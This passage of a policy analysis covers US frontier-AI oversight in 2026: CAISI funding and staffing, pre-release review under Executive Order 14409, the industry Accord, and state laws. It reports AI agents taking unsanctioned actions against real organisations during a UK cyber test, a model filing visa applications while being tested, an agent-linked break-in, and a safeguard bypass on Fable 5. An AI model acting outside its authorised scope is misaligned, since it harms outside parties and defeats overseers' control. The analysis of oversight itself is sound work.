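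Commerce could find some of the money without a new appropriation. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70% is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take almost a tenth of the flexible part and leave less for NIST's other laboratories. Congress is the better source for a permanent increase. According to Transformer, lawmakers tried to bring the amount in the current bill closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule limits it to $20 million a year.

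### Pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal professionals, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. Bonuses can raise an employee's total pay to $250,600, the top of the scale for senior executives. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000, using figures from Levels.fyi, which collects salary data.

Suppose CAISI hired 50 specialists. The Institute for Progress estimates that a post with a $195,200 salary costs about $350,000 in total, so benefits and overheads add roughly $155,000. The table assumes this extra cost stays the same at higher salaries.

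| Cost of 50 specialists | At the federal ceiling | At the industry median |
|---|---|---|
| Salary each | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Salaries for one year | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| With benefits and overheads | $20.25 million | $32.75 million |

Matching industry pay for 50 specialists would cost an extra $12.5 million a year. That is more than CAISI's entire $10 million allocation, but it is only 46% of the administration's request and 15% of an $84 million budget. CAISI cannot afford 50 specialists today, even at the federal pay ceiling. A properly funded centre could pay them the industry median if the law allowed it.

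The median understates what the best researchers earn. Meta has reportedly offered packages worth up to $1.5 billion. No government will match that, but a public body can recruit well for less. In 2025 UK AISI advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, or $195,000, close to the General Schedule limit. It benefits from London salaries being lower than San Francisco's, but it could also offer early access to models, the chance to publish research and direct contact with ministers. CAISI has recently lost some of those advantages.

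Agencies already have ways around the pay limit, though most are narrow. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can approve awards of up to $25,000 and bonuses of up to half an employee's salary, but the $250,600 limit still applies to the total. OPM can exceed that limit for particular jobs by granting "critical position pay." The Pentagon can also hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay them more.

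The America First Policy Institute would extend the Pentagon's method to other agencies, with up to 20 AI experts in each. For CAISI, paying 20 people $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year more than paying them at the pay ceiling. Managers would have to explain to other staff why some colleagues earn twice as much, and could use their discretion over pay to reward friends. A short list of eligible posts, with published salaries, would limit both problems.

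### Hiring speed and temporary posts

Under ordinary federal rules, agencies rank applicants by fixed criteria and follow set procedures for interviews. Since 2023, the Office of Personnel Management has let them skip most of these steps for technical AI jobs, and the permission lasts through 2028. The America First Policy Institute concludes that finding willing candidates is now harder than choosing among them.

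President Biden's October 2023 executive order tried to attract technical experts through a hiring drive called the AI talent surge. By July 2024, the White House reported more than 200 hires across the government. That was quick by federal standards, but many recruits did not stay long. When the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in early 2025, it often dismissed recent hires first because they had the least legal protection.

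The Trump administration started its own recruitment drive in December 2025, when OPM announced the US Tech Force, which places groups of 1,000 fellows in agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, about 35 for each place. This is encouraging evidence that technical workers will consider public service, but expressing interest is much easier than accepting a job, and many of those who did may lack experience with frontier models. OPM plans teams of 30 to 40 fellows at most large agencies, so a typical team would be larger than CAISI.

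The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to have preferential access to the fellows. It also asks Congress for $50 million so that OPM could pay a third of the fellows' salaries, which agencies now pay from their own budgets. CAISI is short of money and would benefit from both changes.

Secondments bring in people who already have the skills. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with their employers. A separate Pentagon programme does the same with private companies. The America First Policy Institute proposes extending that programme across government and creating a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year.

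Temporary staff know the current technology, but they take much of what they learn with them when they leave. Someone on a one-year term may also spend much of it waiting for a security clearance. CAISI would do better to keep permanent staff in charge of its tests, records and relations with companies, and bring in temporary specialists for projects they can finish within their terms.

### Secure compute

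Testers can do much of their work through a company's servers, but some evaluations require the model's weights, and others use secrets about nuclear weapons or government networks. A body that holds both the weights and the secrets becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist a determined state. The facility's computing cluster could be small, at 128 to 512 advanced chips, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's machines.

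Such a facility takes a long time to build, and its cost partly explains why CAISI+ is the most expensive of the three designs. If testers can do the most sensitive work on the companies' premises, the government may not need to store weights at all. But it would then depend on the companies' security and on their continued permission to enter.

The government has little classified computing capacity that CAISI could borrow. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer did not know of anyone else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. The America First Policy Institute wants new or converted data centres with at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months, but these would serve the military and intelligence agencies as a whole.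 CAISI could run its most sensitive tests on a tiny fraction of those chips.

A secure facility also has to keep AI agents from acting outside it. In the cyber test that produced the 19 unsanctioned actions described earlier, UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. UK AISI has more money and people than CAISI, yet its test still endangered outsiders. A government that expands dangerous testing without paying for isolation and monitoring could cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent.

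### The right to publish

Accounts of how CAISI stopped publishing go back to one *Wall Street Journal* story, Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (9 June 2026). The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites it in a footnote.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

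CAISI's later publications suggest that the halt was narrower than some reports implied. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examined a Chinese open-weight model. It then published, with UK AISI, a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and new draft guidance on testing. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But all the model assessments that CAISI has published since June concern Chinese systems. That is consistent with the *Journal*'s account if officials applied the pause mainly to American models.

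The GLM-5.2 assessment shows why publication is useful. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI separately concluded that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Readers can compare the two results and have more confidence in both, but nobody outside government can check CAISI's unpublished work on American models this way.

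Officials have reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat the attack, and a company may need time to fix a flaw. But testers can usually publish their conclusions without explaining how to repeat an attack. UK AISI, for example, published its findings on the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, one of the models that worried US officials.

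On 30 June, Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that its work helped American developers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Congress could turn that request into a rule requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed deadline. Security agencies could ask for particular details to be removed, but anyone who blocked a whole report would have to explain why to Congress in writing.

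### Closeness to the White House

The White House has since moved closer to running the centre. In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House makes the account more credible. The officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a story in the technology news site The Information that Reuters relayed in October. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

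There is a good argument for moving CAISI closer to the president. The centre had little effect on the decision about Mythos and Fable, and an independent office does not protect the public if officials ignore its advice. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

Critics have some grounds to fear that officials could alter findings to suit the AI industry. Cairncross, who would supervise the centre's leaders, reportedly helped to stop their public reports. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Outsiders will find it hard to trust the centre's judgment of Anthropic, favourable or not, if officials choose its leaders partly by their views of the company.

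UK AISI is also close to the head of government, through Leung, yet it still publishes results that embarrass powerful companies and has published an account of its own security failure. This suggests that a testing body can advise political leaders without losing credibility, as long as they do not control its findings. CAISI's directors could brief the White House every week if its scientists had the final say over their technical conclusions and the centre had a right to publish them.

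An informal reporting line offers little protection of this kind, because outsiders cannot see who gave an instruction and Congress does not know whom to question. If the White House wants to direct the centre, it should put the arrangement in writing, including who can assign work, who can delay a report and who can dismiss the director. Early signs of interference would include longer gaps between finished evaluations and public summaries, American models disappearing from the published results, and senior scientists leaving soon after a disputed finding.

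### Staff who move between government and industry

Commercial pressure can also reach a testing body through its staff. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with its models, and one who has just left the company may be too friendly or too hostile. Testers also see several companies' secrets and could take them to a competitor. Yet the people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked for frontier developers. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI recruits from the same small group.

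Refusing to hire people with industry experience would leave the government with weaker testers, so it makes more sense to set rules for what staff do after they arrive and when they leave. The government could bar new staff from evaluating their former employer for a fixed period and require at least two people with different backgrounds to sign each important finding. It could also require departing testers to wait several months, on government pay, before joining a company whose unreleased models they had examined.

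Federal ethics rules already make many officials sell shares that conflict with their work. The America First Policy Institute lists this as one reason AI experts stay away from government, since much of their wealth may be in company stock. Exempting them would be a mistake, because a tester with $5 million in Anthropic shares could gain or lose a large sum from a single report. The government can instead make the rule easier to comply with. Federal law already lets many officials defer capital gains tax when they have to sell, and agencies could give candidates a clear ruling on their shares before they resign.

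The proposed Tech Force Reserve would need stricter limits, because its members would still work for the companies. A Google engineer who spent 130 days a year at CAISI could help build tests or secure the center's computers, but should not examine unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

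## Reviewing models before release and deciding who may use them

Skilled testers can protect the public only if they see a dangerous model in time and somebody acts on what they find. In June 2026, President Trump set up a review procedure in Executive Order 14409, asking developers to let the government examine their models that are best at hacking before anyone outside the company could use them. The order gave officials no power to block a release, but within a month they had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict its next launch.

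### The steps in the order

The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out this sequence:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold.
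3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has selected together with the government. These organisations can use the model to find and fix flaws in important systems before criminals get similar tools.
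6. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and Trump set no limit on their head start, so the public may wait longer. He also made hacking the only ability that determines whether a model qualifies. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, whereas President Biden's 2023 order covered both dangers.

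Trump expressly ruled out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If testers find a serious flaw on the last day, they can ask the company to delay the release, but the order does not let them require it. Companies face no penalty for not taking part. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company cannot use it to challenge the NSA's decision in court.

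Companies cannot opt out of the benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. But the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test a model before release, so how early this compulsory testing can start depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

### Why 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an order in May but postponed it. A draft from that month included a 90-day review, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a news site that cites the Council on Foreign Relations as explaining that officials feared losing ground to China. Tech Jacks Solutions, another secondary source, describes the review as mandatory. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for a 14-day review, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump in person. The White House has not confirmed any of the lobbying.

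The fear about China had some basis, since GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a four-month-old Anthropic model. A 90-day hold would have used up about three months of that lead for customers, though the American company could have kept using the model itself.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, warns that the 30-day review may be too short to identify some risks. The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days over 20 or 60, so the figure looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes.

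### The interventions on record

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

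The company explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could do the same tasks. It then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

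Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick publicly confirmed the government's part in the outcome, writing that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as GovCon Wire reported. Anthropic had also given the US government and UK AISI a chance to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It still lost the product three days after release, and could not have known beforehand what finding would be serious enough to cause that.

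On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it would release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. It did so at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI objected to this process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary users. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the request came from two White House offices. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

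### What unnamed sources add

OpenAI did not say in its announcement who chose the partners, only that it had shared their participation with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, starting with about 20 partners. Altman's public comments make the memo easier to believe. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as reported by teiss, a cybersecurity news site.

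In July, CNBC reported a much broader change, a programme called Gold Eagle under which Anthropic and OpenAI would need Washington's approval before giving any partner early access to a new model. Until then, each company had run its own scheme, Project Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the story to two people familiar with the matter. Quartz's July account (2026) mentions only one and wrongly describes Fable 5 as still off the market.

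A White House official denied the report, telling journalists that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of the word "approve". Still, the evidence for Gold Eagle is weaker than for the June interventions, because neither company has described such a rule on the record. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but Trump gave it no say over customers. If Gold Eagle grew out of that clearinghouse, officials greatly expanded its purpose.

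### The secret framework

Trump gave agencies 60 days to turn his outline into working rules, known as the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, they met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about that, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the system in *The Many Open Questions*.

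Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended briefings and would not give their names. In *Scoop* (Axios, 4 August 2026), they described rules under which:

- a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two;
- open models are exempt, and nothing restricts them after release;
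- the model under review sits in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does;
- officials from several agencies carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That saves testers from examining versions that will soon change, but it leaves internal use unreviewed.

A month later, a second *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported that officials had not let companies photograph the final document, so even the firms in the room were working partly from memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". The document also had no process for publicly reporting accidents that models cause before release.

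The first major test came on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI gave it first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to offer it to paying customers within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra probably meets the government's threshold, but outsiders cannot check because they do not know what the threshold is. They also cannot tell whether officials helped to choose the first users.

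### Licensing without a law, or review without power

Critics on the left and right fear that the government has begun to license AI models without asking Congress. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It says the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's decision two weeks later was voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute similarly told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

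The center warns of favouritism. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or name one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other that status. The center presents both cases as hypothetical and has no evidence that either has happened. They are possible because nobody outside the process would know what standard officials had applied. In August, five Democratic senators asked several cabinet members what that standard is, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

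Just Security, a legal journal, predicts that courts will block any compulsory permit that lacks a basis in statute. That would protect a company that refused and sued, but it would do little for one that gave in to a request, because there would be no order for a judge to strike down. Officials relied on existing export control powers against Anthropic.

People who want stronger oversight worry instead that if developers can ignore a review's result, it will stop only the companies that choose to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the system could miss a dangerous model even with good testing if a major developer declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow. Anthropic, despite its treatment in June, believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent and fair process set out in law.

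The events of 2026 fit the first fear better. Officials had no licensing power, but they got what they wanted from two companies in one month. Review without a veto still offers some protection, since a cooperative company may fix what testers find and trusted partners gain time to repair their systems. But these benefits depend on goodwill. A company that was short of money or behind its rivals might release a model despite officials' objections, leaving them to improvise as they did with Fable 5.

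The government therefore has too much informal influence and too little formal authority. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" in comments to Politico reported by PYMNTS. He blamed the failure to hire experts beforehand. A narrow power to delay a release would address both concerns if Congress attached conditions, such as a published standard, written reasons, a fixed time limit and a quick appeal to a judge. The Center for American Progress, despite its worries about abuse, also supports a temporary power to delay releases. Bills before Congress take different approaches to such a power.

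### Whether secrecy favours large companies

In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). Officials had briefed selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source ones.

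The charge is partly right, because large developers commented on the draft, heard the final version and can call the officials who wrote it. A smaller company whose next model might pass the threshold has to guess how long its launch will take and what security it must pay for. Semafor reported a concern in the industry that such firms may stay out of the review because they know too little about it, which would also leave the government with less information.

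But under the coverage rules, most companies with weaker models would not face a review, and developers of open models are exempt however capable their systems are. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another former Biden adviser, warned that exempting open models could boost Chinese open-source companies. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers would have no reason to volunteer for an American review anyway. In early August, the administration was already considering extending the reviews to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw an open model afterwards.

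Defenders of secrecy told The Daily Signal that the framework involves national security and is still changing. National security justifies hiding the tests, but not who conducts the review or how a company applies. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a hostile state could learn what worries the NSA. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made the same distinction between the benchmark and the programme. That the framework is still changing is an even weaker reason for secrecy, because agencies regularly revise published rules.

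Tech Policy Press suggests a workable compromise in which officials would keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Some companies would prepare for a review they turn out not to need, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of letting every developer plan on the same information.

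### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two fixes that would keep the order's basic design. One addresses the NSA director's role in both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, which means nobody outside the process can catch a technical mistake.

The federation would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres (FFRDCs) as assessors. Its candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and suitable staff, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the programme through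 which the government approves cloud services.

These centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon pays for them, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could catch a badly designed test, but they might hesitate to contradict their main customer about a politically sensitive model. Sending their findings to the intelligence committees in Congress, as well as to the NSA, would make a disagreement harder to hide.

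The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The other repair would have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on an organisation's function. These might admit companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software, whatever their relations with the White House. An applicant that officials rejected could then point to the criteria it met.

Published criteria should add little time to a review once NIST has written them, and might save some by settling arguments in advance. Assessors would require more time and resources. The federation acknowledges this burden but considers it manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. A review could still finish in 30 days if the assessors test alongside the NSA, but would take 45 if they start after the NSA has finished and need 15 days.

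### How many reviews would run at once

Longer reviews also need more staff, because more of them overlap. The average number under way equals the number of covered models released a year, multiplied by the days each review takes and divided by 365. If developers released 36 covered models a year and each review took 30 days, the government would have about three reviews under way on average (36 × 30 / 365).

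| Qualifying releases a year | 14-day reviews | 30-day reviews | 45-day reviews | 90-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 72 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 |

The number of reviews under way at once doubles if either the number of releases or the length of a review doubles. With 36 releases a year, the 90-day review in the May draft would have meant almost nine reviews at once, compared with fewer than two under the 14-day review that the companies reportedly wanted.

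The average workload understates the problem, because companies do not space out their launches. If the 36 releases came at random, five or more reviews would overlap about 18% of the time. In practice, competitors often launch close together. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 17 days before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, so 30-day reviews of the two would have overlapped for 13 days. If each review occupied ten testers full time, an average month would require 30 people, as many as CAISI employs, and a busy month with five reviews at once would require 50. The NSA also has staff, but they have other work.

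The number of qualifying models will probably rise as well. If the threshold stays the same as models improve, cheaper and smaller models will start to pass it. The NSA could raise the threshold each year, on the grounds that a new model adds little danger when the public can already use several like it. Or it could give such models a shorter test. If 24 of the 36 models needed only 10 days and the other 12 needed the full 30, the average number of reviews under way at once would fall from three to about 1.6.

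After a model is released, officials could publish the dates its review began and ended without revealing anything about the tests. Reviews that regularly ran past 30 days would suggest that the agencies had too few testers. If one company's models repeatedly took twice as long to review as similar models from its competitors, Congress would have reason to ask why.

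## Choosing between voluntary pledges and binding law

The review under Executive Order 14409 works only while developers cooperate. A government that wants something more dependable can collect public promises from the companies or write duties into law. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration chose to collect promises. Several states had already passed laws, and members of Congress had drafted federal bills.

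### The Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. White House statements now list SpaceX instead of xAI, because Musk merged the two companies in February. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

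The text takes up one page and describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
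3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump told reporters that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. METR and UK AISI have shown that outsiders can do it when companies give them access.

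The signatories disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported.

The third layer is weaker than it sounds. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a developer with lax controls could pass if they work as designed. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe enough to use.

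### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until the six companies agreed on some at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on a White House statement.

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for its technical controls |
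| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls, and tried to convene independent directors to check that it is following the Accord |

Dates make the promises easier to check. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The White House also worded the last commitment more softly than the others, saying that a company "will aim" to have its committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

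The order of the deadlines is also a problem. An auditor hired on 31 December may have no minimum standards to test against for another month. A board committee that meets on 31 January could be reviewing standards adopted the same day, with no audit report to read. The first round can therefore show that a company has set up the four layers, but probably not that they work. Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because they announced their outside evaluators in the autumn.

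### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials who negotiated these dates belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure.

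The task force acted before it had a charter. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while the company was testing it, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In response, the task force told all AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it at once. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

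They adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover three areas:

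- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

The public accounts attach the 120 days to the task force's own work, so the advisers may not have to finish by February.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a reporting system meant to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The White House said the October meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

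If companies use it, a reporting system would fill one of the worst gaps in what officials know. The task force's leaders say they will not tolerate delay, but the task force has no legal power of its own to punish a company that reports late. They have to rely on powers that other agencies already hold, or on the informal pressure that officials used in June.

### What already binds the companies

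Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Below, the New York and California details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
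| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes, on average, during the third quarter of 2026. The publicity and the legal record would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

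These laws mostly require companies to write down their own safety rules, follow them and report serious failures. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, but they start a year after the companies' first Accord deadlines. None of these laws requires the government to test models before release.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state regulation. Trump had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws he considers "onerous", and Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* names Colorado and New York among the targets. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify such laws and write rules that could cut broadband funding to states that have them. Commerce had missed its deadlines for this work by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The president cannot repeal state laws, so AI companies have to comply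 with them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

The FTC can act without a new statute because it already enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

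This power could give the Accord some legal weight. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, and no auditor does, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. The commission would still have to show that the claim misled customers about something that mattered to them. It also cannot use a deception case to set a safety standard, and companies that promise little would have little exposure to such cases. Another complication is that Ferguson leads an agency investigating two of the companies whose voluntary promises he helped to negotiate. Either company could reasonably wonder whether concessions in one process would help it in the other.

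Private lawsuits also put pressure on developers. In a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs argue that the company broke California's computer fraud law and that its agents' autonomy is no excuse. Duball noted that Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A large award would get every developer's attention, but courts act after the damage, and they may take years to settle who is responsible for an agent's conduct.

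### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed two ways to make oversight compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte would have federally licensed private auditors do most of the checking. He developed this approach with the Democrat Lori Trahan in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, and then in his own bill in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026).

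All three texts use the same measure of a frontier model, training that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
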